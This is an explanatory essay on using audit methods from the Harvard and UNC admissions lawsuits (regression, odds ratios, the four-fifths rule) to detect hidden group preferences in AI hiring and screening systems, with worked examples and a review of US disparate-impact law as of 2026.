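# Can statistical audits from admissions law detect hidden group preferences in AI decision systems?

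## The question and the legal terms it rests on

Many employers now run job applications through an AI system before a person reads them, and some lenders and universities use similar software to rank or filter applicants. An audit for group preference uses records of who applied and who got through to estimate whether belonging to a particular group changed a person's chances. Economists did this in the lawsuits over race in American university admissions, using applicants' files to estimate how much race counted. An auditor who applies the same method to an AI system is checking whether it gives members of some group an advantage that its operator does not disclose.

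The operator may be hiding the advantage or may not know about it. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts how Amazon discovered in 2015 that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but never used was penalizing résumés from women. Workday, which sells human-resources software, must face a California lawsuit over claims that its AI tools unlawfully screened out applicants to other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

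### Treatment, impact and preference

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions is restricted by law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Courts decide what each term covers. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, for instance, the Supreme Court held that discrimination based on sexual orientation is a form of sex discrimination, so an employer who rejects someone for being gay, or for being straight, has used a protected attribute.

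Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It requires intent, but not ill will. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, include decisions that use race as a means to some other goal as well as decisions meant to harm. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because they showed large racial disparities and it feared a lawsuit from the groups that had done badly. A mostly white group of firefighters sued and won. Regardless of how the city felt about its white firefighters, it had discarded the results because of the race of the people who passed, and it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

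Disparate impact requires no such motive. The term covers a rule that is neutral on its face but selects one group at a lower rate without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court read this idea into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, describes the facts of the case. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

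A gap between groups is therefore only the start of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that would produce a smaller gap and that the employer refuses to adopt. Grossman and colleagues contrast Duke Power's diploma rule with a technology company that requires its software engineers to have a computer science degree. The degree requirement also excludes Black applicants at a higher rate, but the company has a defense because the degree plausibly teaches skills the job uses.

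A group preference is a pattern of decisions in which members of one group have a higher chance of selection than otherwise equal members of another. Amazon's résumé tool had a group preference for men. Whether a court would also call that disparate treatment depends on intent, and with software it is hard to say whose intent should count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* lists several possibilities: the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose that data and tuned the system, and the people who use it. A statistician can measure a group preference without settling whose intent counts, but calling it disparate treatment requires a further argument about why the preference exists.

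Lawyers disagree about how much of disparate-impact law is valid. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers into race-based decisions like New Haven's, and that a disparity should matter only where it supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, defends disparate impact as a protection for qualified workers of all backgrounds against screens that do not measure what a job requires. As Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the department's opinion does not change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact suits. If courts did adopt the department's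 reading, disparate-impact cases would become more like intentional-discrimination cases, since both would depend on whether a preference explains the disparity.

### What the admissions cases tested

In June 2023 the Supreme Court decided *Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) v. Harvard* and a companion case against the University of North Carolina (UNC). SFFA is an organization whose members include applicants who said the universities had rejected them because of their race. The Court held that both admissions programs violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* (2023) sorts the Court's reasons into three groups: the programs had no measurable objectives, they used race to disadvantage and stereotype some students, and they had no end point. Places are limited, so in the Court's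 view favoring some applicants because of race necessarily disadvantages others. The Court still allowed universities to consider, within limits, what an applicant writes about race in an essay.

The Constitution's equal protection clause applies to government bodies, and Harvard is private. But Harvard takes federal money, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin. The Court reads Title VI as imposing the same standard as the equal protection clause, so that standard applied to both universities.

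The audits in these cases tested for disparate treatment, not disparate impact, although both kinds of analysis start from a table of groups and admission rates. The economists estimated whether, and how much, an applicant's race itself changed the decision after accounting for grades, test scores and the rest of the file. A university whose neutral admissions rule happened to admit one group at a lower rate would not have violated the standard at issue.

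SFFA could hardly have sued under Title VI over anything but intentional discrimination. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001, published on FindLaw), the plaintiff challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driver's license exam only in English. She argued that the policy had the effect of discriminating by national origin, known as disparate impact, which a federal regulation prohibited. The Court treated it as beyond dispute that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It held that private individuals may sue over intentional discrimination but not to enforce the disparate impact regulations. It did not decide whether the English-only exam was discriminatory. The Department of Justice (2025) has since deleted disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, and the Education Department dropped the standard for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department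 rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

In the admissions cases, Harvard and UNC did not dispute that they took race into account, so both sides accepted that a racial preference existed, and the statistical work largely concerned its size and consequences. The auditor of an AI system has no such admission to start from and must first show that a preference exists.

The auditor also may not presume which group benefits. Until recently, some courts made a similar presumption. A worker without direct evidence of discrimination usually begins by showing that she had a protected trait, was qualified, suffered an adverse decision, and was treated worse than someone without the trait. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, which the worker can try to show is a pretext. Five federal appeals courts also required plaintiffs from majority groups to show "background circumstances" suggesting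 that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. One way to do this was to present statistics showing a pattern of such discrimination.

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services, lost in the lower courts under that rule. Her supervisors had given the promotion she sought to a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement, holding that Title VII protects every individual on the same terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the department had discriminated. Courts may still consider statistical evidence of a pattern of discrimination against a majority group, but they may not require it only from majority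 plaintiffs. An audit built for use in court should therefore look for preferences in either direction and apply the same standard of proof to both.

### The screening example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and an AI system decides who advances to an interview. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B and is either highly qualified or less qualified.

| Applicants | Number | Advanced | Selection rate |
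|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A, highly qualified | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Group A, less qualified | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Group A, all | 600 | 210 | 35% |
| Group B, highly qualified | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Group B, less qualified | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Group B, all | 400 | 130 | 32.5% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favorable decision. Overall, group A has a slightly higher rate, at 35% against 32.5% for group B. But group B's rate is 10 percentage points higher among both the highly qualified and the less qualified applicants.

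Half of group A's applicants are highly qualified, compared with only a quarter of group B's, and the system advances highly qualified people far more often. This raises group A's overall rate enough to hide the system's preference for group B. If half of group B's applicants were also highly qualified, its overall rate would be 45%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

An auditor who compares only overall rates would correctly calculate a small gap in favor of A, too small to fail the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb for selection rates. If the auditor instead compared equally qualified applicants, the calculation would also be correct but would show a substantial preference for B.

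### Odds, regression and "holding constant"

The simplest way to hold qualification constant is to compare applicants within the same band, because any remaining difference between the groups cannot come from a difference in band. The table is enough for two bands, but real files contain many more characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of applicants in the example, so most applicants would have few or no exact matches.

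Regression avoids this by assuming a formula that links the characteristics to the decision and estimating it from all the applicants at once. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no decisions, works with odds. If *p* is the probability of advancing, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). A highly qualified member of B has a 70% probability of advancing, so the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. For a highly qualified member of A, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.56.

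Readers often confuse an odds ratio with a ratio of probabilities. For probabilities of 70% and 60%, the ratio of probabilities is 1.17 and the odds ratio is 1.56. Among less qualified applicants, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, the gap is still 10 points but the odds ratio is 2.25, because the same step in probability changes the odds by a larger proportion when the probabilities are low.

For the screening example the formula is:

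log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (member of B) + *c* × (highly qualified)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 otherwise. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, positive or negative, so the formula always gives a probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the decisions in the records as likely as possible. Here those values are about −2.09, 0.64 and 2.45.

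The auditor cares most about *b*. Raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power *b* converts it back to an odds ratio, which shows that a member of B has about 1.89 times the odds of advancing that a member of A in the same band has. That figure falls between the true ratios of 1.56 and 2.25 because the formula allows only one group effect. The formula also fits the data imperfectly. It predicts that 73% of B's highly qualified applicants advance, but the system advanced 70%.

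If the auditor leaves qualification out of the formula, the odds ratio for group B drops to 0.89, which makes B appear slightly disadvantaged. The choice of controls (the characteristics that a regression holds constant) can therefore change the direction of the result as well as its size. Grossman and colleagues describe regressions of this form, with a term for race and a long list of controls, as the standard way empirical researchers look for disparate treatment. They also warn that researchers often control for too much, since the method assumes that every control is itself free of racial motivation.

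### What an admissions-style audit needs

The method makes four demands on the data, and the screening example would fall apart without any one of them.

1. The auditor needs complete records, covering the applicants whom the system rejected as well as those it advanced, and including the information that the system used. A list of the 340 people who advanced shows 210 from A and 130 from B, which means nothing until the auditor knows how many applied.

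2. There has to be a defensible measure of qualification. The finding that B is ahead by 10 points is only as good as the sorting into bands. If whoever sorted the applicants underrated members of B, some of the "less qualified" people in that group were really highly qualified, and part of the apparent preference for B is an error in the measure.

3. Somebody must have recorded which group each applicant belongs to. Without that column the auditor can see that the system advanced 62.5% of highly qualified applicants and 15% of the others, and can say nothing about A and B.

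4. The effect of group has to be separable from everything else that influenced the decision. Suppose that every member of B attended one college, that no member of A did, and that the system gives extra points for that college. No regression on these records could divide the 10-point gap between the college and the group, because the two never occur apart.

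## Selection-rate tests from disparate-impact law

Selection-rate tests require no measure of qualification, so they need much less data than an admissions-style audit and are easy to run on an AI system. Without that measure, they can also miss a group preference or indicate one where none exists.

### The three legal steps

A plaintiff must first show adverse impact, meaning that a particular practice selects one group at a substantially lower rate. At the Alaskan salmon cannery in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The Supreme Court refused to infer adverse impact from that imbalance and required the workers to identify the hiring practice that caused it. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes, left this requirement in place. So if an employer uses an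 AI score, a written test and an interview, the plaintiff has to identify which of them causes the gap.

In the second step, the employer must justify the practice as "job-related" and "consistent with business necessity," terms that Title VII does not define. According to Grossman and colleagues, the justification courts require can vary with the size of the disparity, who makes the decision, and whether people can acquire the characteristic that causes the gap or are born with it.

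At the third step, the plaintiff's less discriminatory alternative must be feasible and equally effective. An employer need not spend tens of thousands of dollars assessing each applicant. Software makes this step more important because a statistical model may predict performance better than the existing procedure and also narrow the gap in selection rates. Courts have not settled whether an employer that relies on interviews must then switch to the model.

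### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for the first step, detecting adverse impact. The auditor divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8, the auditor treats it as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, that is, shown by an accepted method that it is job-related.

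With few applicants, a low ratio can easily be an accident. If 5 of 10 people advance from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, yet changing the result for one person in each group would make the rates equal. Auditors therefore often add a test of statistical significance:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*q*(1 − *q*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the higher and lower selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and *q* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the system really selected both groups at the same rate, *z* would be at least 1.96 or at most −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

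In the screening example, group B's impact ratio is 32.5/35, or 0.93, and *z* is 0.8. The system passes both tests, even though it favors B among equally qualified applicants.

Applying the rule within each band helps only partly. Among less qualified applicants, A's ratio is 10%/20%, or 0.5, and *z* is 3.4, so the system fails. Among highly qualified applicants, A's ratio is 60%/70%, or 0.86, so it passes. The gap is 10 percentage points in both bands, but it lowers the ratio more when few applicants are selected.

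The rule can also flag a system that treats the two groups identically. Suppose a second system advances 60% of the highly qualified applicants and 10% of the less qualified from each group. Group A's overall rate stays at 35%, but Group B's falls to 22.5% because only a quarter of its applicants are highly qualified.

| System | A's rate | B's rate | Impact ratio for B | Equally qualified applicants |
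|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The screening example | 35% | 32.5% | 0.93 | B favored |
| Identical treatment | 35% | 22.5% | 0.64 | Treated alike |
| Identical treatment, then 22 more from B | 35% | 28% | 0.80 | B favored |

The system with no group preference fails badly, and its *z* of 4.2 makes chance an implausible explanation. Its operator could make it pass by advancing 22 more members of B, but that would create a preference. This illustrates the Office of Legal Counsel's complaint that liability for effects alone pressures employers to make race-based decisions.

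The second system's operator would have a defense at step two if the qualification bands reflect skills the job requires. If the bands resemble Duke Power's diploma rule, the failed test has exposed a barrier that keeps capable people out. The ratio is the same in both situations, so an auditor cannot use it to distinguish them.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Which applicants are counted together also matters. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all.

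Pymetrics scores applicants on how they play online games, not on their résumés. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the company trains a model to tell apart the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The study treats all other applicants as rejected, because an average position drew 2,404 applications and a hiring manager was unlikely to look beyond the recommended ones.

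Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooling, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, so they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5%.

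| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The number of positions varies because the test needs enough applicants who reported their race. Without the correction for chance, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants.

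Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.7% applied to at least one such position. For Asian applicants, the figures are 14.7% and 18.5%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in those positions, about 11,500 more Black and 29,300 more Asian applications would have succeeded.

Published summaries mix up some of these numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), written by the researchers themselves, gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. Its figure of 40,000 is the number of extra recommendations for the two groups combined, whereas the figure of nearly 40,000 in Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) is the number of Black applications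 to the affected positions.

Pooling results across jobs hides adverse impact when gaps in different jobs offset each other. Suppose a vendor's models recommend 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. Each group gets 110 recommendations out of 200, so the pooled ratio is 1. Yet the white selection rate is only 0.75 times the Black rate for warehouse jobs, and the Black rate is only 0.6 times the white rate for finance jobs. An employer hires for one job at a time, and the federal guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job.

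These results establish only the first step of a plaintiff's case. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the games predict performance, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. If Black applicants for a position have a ratio of 0.7, the model may favor other applicants of equal ability, or the games may measure something the job needs on which the groups that happened to apply differ. A position that passes the test can still conceal a preference, as in the screening example. Selection rates therefore cannot support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that the AI system discriminated against Black and Asian applicants.

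About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result.

The study does show that selection rates can differ by race even when obvious signs of race are removed. The games contain no explicit demographic information, and pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model it builds. The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions for each position were independent. Because so many employers rely on one vendor, a flaw in its method could keep the same person from getting several jobs.

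### Why error rates and averages mislead

Besides selection rates, an auditor might compare the system's mistakes or the average scores of the people it selects. Both comparisons can show a gap between groups even when one cut-off applies to everyone. The first checks whether the system rejects capable members of B more often than capable members of A. The second is based on the theory that a favored group gets in with lower scores.

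Suppose that, among the same 1,000 applicants, 80% of the highly qualified and 20% of the less qualified would do the job well. A system advances all of the highly qualified applicants and only them. Group A contains 300 people who would do well, and the system rejects 60 of them, or 20%. Group B contains 140, and the system also rejects 60 of those, or 43%. The system looks more than twice as hard on capable members of B, although it applies the same rule to both groups, because a larger share of B's capable members are in the less qualified band.

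Comparing average scores can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose a system advances everyone who scores at least 70. In group A, 100 of the people advanced score 90 and 100 score 70, for an average of 80. In group B, 20 score 90 and 80 score 70, for an average of 74. Both groups faced the same standard, but B's lower average could be mistaken for evidence of an easier one. Now suppose the system lowers the standard for B to 60 and advances 100 members of B who score 90 and 50 who score 60. B's average would also be 80, so comparing averages would not reveal the preference.

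Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A cut-off makes a difference only to applicants near it, but averages and error rates also include people far from the cut-off, who would get the same decision under any plausible one. So a gap in average test scores between admitted students of different races does not by itself prove that a university set different standards.

### The case against error-rate measures

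Grossman and colleagues use inframarginality to criticize a measure of disparate impact that the economist David Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2022 for bail decisions. In their example, two groups have 100 defendants each, with 30 high-risk defendants in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2. Low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of violating the terms of release, and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. A judge who can perfectly distinguish the two risk levels releases every low-risk defendant and detains every high-risk one.

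Of the defendants who would comply if released, the judge releases 78% in Group 1 and 69% in Group 2. Of those who would violate the terms, the judge releases 37% and 27%. Arnold's measure weights the two differences by the shares of all defendants who would comply (79%) and who would not (21%):

(0.78 − 0.69) × 0.79 + (0.37 − 0.27) × 0.21 ≈ 0.1

A result above zero suggests disparate impact against Group 2. To lower it, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones. Grossman and colleagues argue that this cannot be what the law means by disparate impact, because the law accepts a disparity that a legitimate goal justifies. In their simulations, the measure correctly shows no disparate impact only when both groups have the same mix of risks or when the risk level predicts behavior perfectly.

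The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends using a gap in error rates only as a reason to investigate further. Grossman and colleagues reply that selection rates already serve this purpose and are well established in case law. Most people also understand that unequal selection rates can have an innocent explanation, but someone without statistical training could easily mistake unequal error rates for proof of discrimination. This risk is a good reason to keep error rates out of the first legal step, though it matters less for an auditor who understands the problem.

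They prefer two other methods. The first, risk-adjusted regression, estimates each person's risk or qualification and then checks whether group membership still predicts the decision. It addresses the first two legal steps together. In the second, the analyst looks for a less discriminatory alternative by ranking everyone on estimated risk or qualification, applying a single threshold, and comparing the resulting disparity with the actual one.

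They tried both on about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers searched 20% of stopped Black people, 15% of Hispanic people and 9% of white people at their discretion. At several large agencies, search rates still differed between these groups among people with similar estimated chances of carrying contraband. Under threshold rules, officers could have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller disparities. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, partly because they had to assume that officers searched people only to find contraband.

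The threshold method gives a less convenient answer in the screening example, where the system advances 340 people, 250 of them highly qualified. A rule based only on qualification would fill all 340 places from the 400 highly qualified applicants. If it took 85% of the highly qualified applicants in each group, 42.5% of A and 21.25% of B would advance, an impact ratio of 0.5. This rule would select better-qualified people and end the preference for B, but it would increase the overall disparity. A search for less discriminatory alternatives can therefore steer an auditor away from a rule that would remove a hidden preference.

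Both methods also depend on how qualification is estimated. Police learn whether people were carrying contraband only by searching them, and employers learn how well people perform only by hiring them. If the estimate understates one group's ability, it can make a biased decision look justified.

### The present state of the law

Federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 an executive order told the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, states that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The Justice and Education Departments then changed their regulations. The Federal Trade Commission has also renounced disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed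 its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would make all three steps harder for plaintiffs. They would have to prove that the practice itself, and no outside factor, caused the disparity. Employers would need to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and even high-school graduation requirements would start with a presumption in their favor. Any alternative a plaintiff proposes would have to work equally well, taking cost into account. The opinion also concludes, based partly on *Ames*, that majority and minority groups can bring disparate-impact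 claims on the same terms.

According to the opinion, the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Without the Uniform Guidelines, the four-fifths rule would lose its official source, but plaintiffs could still use selection rates to prove adverse impact under Title VII.

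The Supreme Court may change disparate-impact law more than the agencies can. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a dispute over race in middle-school admissions (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). The case concerns the role of disparate-impact evidence and could affect employment law too, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

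Private suits under Title VII survive the Justice Department's opinion, and so do state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The proposed 2023 class action against Workday combines federal and state claims. The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that California's law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a disability claim that the software screens people out based on indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the proper procedure.

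None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. According to Claims Journal, the company calls the claims false and says its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if the software works that way, a disparate-impact claim could succeed, because such a claim does not require that a practice use protected traits.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates hiring algorithms directly, through independent bias audits that calculate impact ratios. In practice, employers decide whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from multiple employers, and that its worked example appears to merge all of that data. Merging the pymetrics data this way would give Black applicants a passing ratio of 0.90 and hide the 82 positions that failed.

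## How admissions audits measure a racial preference and simulate its removal

A selection-rate test uses only each applicant's group and the decision. Harvard and UNC handed over much fuller records in the SFFA lawsuits, including grades, test scores and admissions officers' ratings of each applicant. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2023) used those records in *What the Students for Fair Admissions Cases Reveal About Racial Preferences* to estimate how much an applicant's race changed the chance of admission and how many applicants of each race the universities would have admitted if race had not counted.

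These estimates come from SFFA's side of the litigation. Peter Arcidiacono, an economist at Duke University, was SFFA's expert witness in both cases, and Josh Kinsler worked for SFFA as a consultant, though SFFA did not fund the paper. The three economists no longer had the applicant files when they wrote the paper, so they used the expert reports and other public court documents.

### The applicants and their academic index

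The Harvard data cover 142,728 domestic applicants to the Classes of 2014 to 2019. The economists left out recruited athletes, children of alumni, faculty and staff, and applicants connected to donors, because including them would distort the estimated weight of grades and other qualities for everyone else. For UNC, they analyzed 57,225 applicants from North Carolina separately from 105,632 out-of-state applicants. UNC is much more selective with out-of-state applicants because it faces penalties if more than 18% of its enrolling students come from outside the state.

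| | Harvard | UNC, out of state | UNC, in state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Admission rate, all applicants | 5.5% | 13.5% | 47.9% |
| Black | 7.6% | 16.7% | 30.5% |
| Hispanic | 6.2% | 20.2% | 41.0% |
| Asian American | 5.1% | 16.6% | 53.6% |
| White | 4.9% | 10.9% | 50.9% |

The four-fifths rule would indicate adverse impact on white applicants at Harvard, who were admitted at 0.65 times the rate for Black applicants, and on Black applicants from North Carolina at UNC, who were admitted at 0.57 times the rate for Asian Americans. Yet Arcidiacono and colleagues conclude that both universities gave Black applicants a large preference. In UNC's in-state pool, as in the screening example, the favored group still had the lowest overall admission rate because fewer of its members had strong grades and test scores.

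An academic index combines grades and test scores into one number. Harvard's admissions office calculates one from SAT scores, subject tests and high school grades, on a scale from 60 to 240. UNC has no such index, so the economists put each applicant's SAT score and grades on a common scale and added them. They then sorted each applicant pool into deciles, ten groups of roughly equal size, from the lowest index scores in the first decile to the highest in the tenth.

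Applicants in the same decile have similar academic records, but their chances differed sharply by race. In the fifth decile, just below the middle, the admission rates were:

| Fifth decile | Harvard | UNC, out of state | UNC, in state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 22.4% | 39.6% | 71.2% |
| Hispanic | 9.1% | 16.0% | 53.7% |
| White | 2.6% | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Asian American | 1.9% | 1.4% | 28.7% |

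At Harvard, a Black applicant in this decile was almost nine times as likely to get in as a white applicant and 12 times as likely as an Asian American. Even in the fourth decile, Harvard admitted 12.8% of Black applicants, about the same as its 12.7% admission rate for Asian Americans in the top decile.

The overall rates differ much less because the groups are spread unevenly across the deciles. About 38% of Black applicants to Harvard were in the bottom decile, from which Harvard admitted almost nobody of any race. Fewer than 1% were in the top decile, compared with 18% of Asian American applicants.

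Harvard rejected about 85% of the white applicants in its top decile, so it was plainly choosing on more than academics. Black and Hispanic applicants were weaker on most of Harvard's ratings, which makes it less likely that other strengths explain the gaps. Admissions officers gave a high extracurricular rating to 28% of Asian American applicants, 24% of white applicants, 17% of Hispanic applicants and 16% of Black applicants. They also tended to rate letters from teachers and counselors higher for white and Asian American applicants. A decile table cannot account for all of these factors at once, so the economists used regression.

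### From a sparse model to a full one

Their model starts from a simple picture of how a university decides:

quality = *zβ* + *ε*

Here *z* is the applicant's recorded characteristics, *β* is the weight the university gives to each of them, and *ε* is everything the university noticed that the records leave out. The university admits applicants whose quality exceeds a cut-off, and a racial preference is a lower cut-off for one group. If *ε* follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the model is a logistic regression like the one in the screening example, and the coefficient for a group measures how far its cut-off lies below the one for white applicants.

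The economists estimated the model several times, adding controls each time. The sparse version for Harvard includes controls such as sex, parents' education, family disadvantage and year of application. A second version adds test scores and grades. The full version adds the admissions officers' ratings and characteristics of the applicant's high school and neighborhood, and it lets the effect of race vary with sex and disadvantage. It has 319 controls for Harvard and about 115 for UNC. The full Harvard model omits the personal rating, which the economists believe already contains a racial preference.

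| Black applicants compared with white applicants | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harvard, sparse | 0.53 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Harvard, with academics | 2.42 | 11.2 | 0.26 |
| Harvard, full | 3.77 | 43.5 | 0.56 |
| UNC in state, sparse | −0.59 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| UNC in state, with academics | 1.85 | 6.4 | 0.59 |
| UNC in state, full | 3.54 | 34.5 | 0.73 |

At UNC, a Black applicant from North Carolina appears to be at a disadvantage until the model accounts for grades and test scores, and then appears to have an advantage, as in the screening example. Chance cannot explain the results of the full models. Harvard's coefficient is 3.77, and sampling error would typically move it by only about 0.1, its standard error.

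The full model's odds ratio of 43.5 for Black applicants applies to men whom Harvard had not flagged as coming from a poor background. Among disadvantaged men, the odds ratio for Black applicants relative to white applicants is about 9. The ratio is smaller because Harvard gave white applicants a substantial bonus for disadvantage but gave Black applicants almost none on top of the racial preference. Hispanic applicants also received a preference, with an odds ratio of about 7 for men who were not disadvantaged.

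Pseudo-R² measures how well a model fits the decisions. It compares the model's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual decisions, with that of a model in which every applicant has the same chance:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood with equal chances)

A value of 0 means the controls do not help predict decisions, and 1 means they predict every decision perfectly. By convention, 0.2 to 0.4 is an excellent fit.

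Arcidiacono and colleagues also checked the model's fit by ranking applicants on their predicted chances and filling each class from the top. By their estimate, this method identifies 64% of the applicants Harvard admitted, compared with 5% for a random draw. For UNC's in-state applicants, it identifies 92%. The method also gets 96% of all Harvard decisions right, but this is a weaker test because Harvard rejects nearly everyone, so random selection would get 90% right. A model with this many controls might overfit, matching the data used to estimate it but predicting other decisions poorly. For UNC, the economists therefore also predicted decisions they had held back from the estimation, and accuracy barely fell. They lacked the records to repeat this check for Harvard.

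An unrecorded quality could account for the race coefficient only if it strongly affected admission and was much more common in one racial group among otherwise similar applicants. The better the model predicts decisions, the less an unrecorded quality could have affected them. The model misses about a third of the people Harvard admitted, so such a quality could have had a larger effect there than at UNC.

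The economists argue that any remaining error probably makes the preferences look too small. They reason that Black and Hispanic applicants were weaker on average in the qualities the universities recorded, so they were probably weaker in the unrecorded ones too. Economists often make this assumption, and the universities' heavy recruiting of minority applicants gives it some support. It could still be wrong, because admissions officers may have seen strengths in those applicants' files that no rating captured.

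### What an odds ratio of 43 means

Harvard's odds ratio of 43.5 for Black applicants multiplies the odds of admission, not the probability. For example, a white man from a family that is not disadvantaged, with a 5% chance of admission, has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. If Harvard had treated him as a Black applicant with the same record, his odds would have been 43.5 times as high, or 2.29. That is a probability of 2.29/3.29, or 69.6%, about 14 times his original chance.

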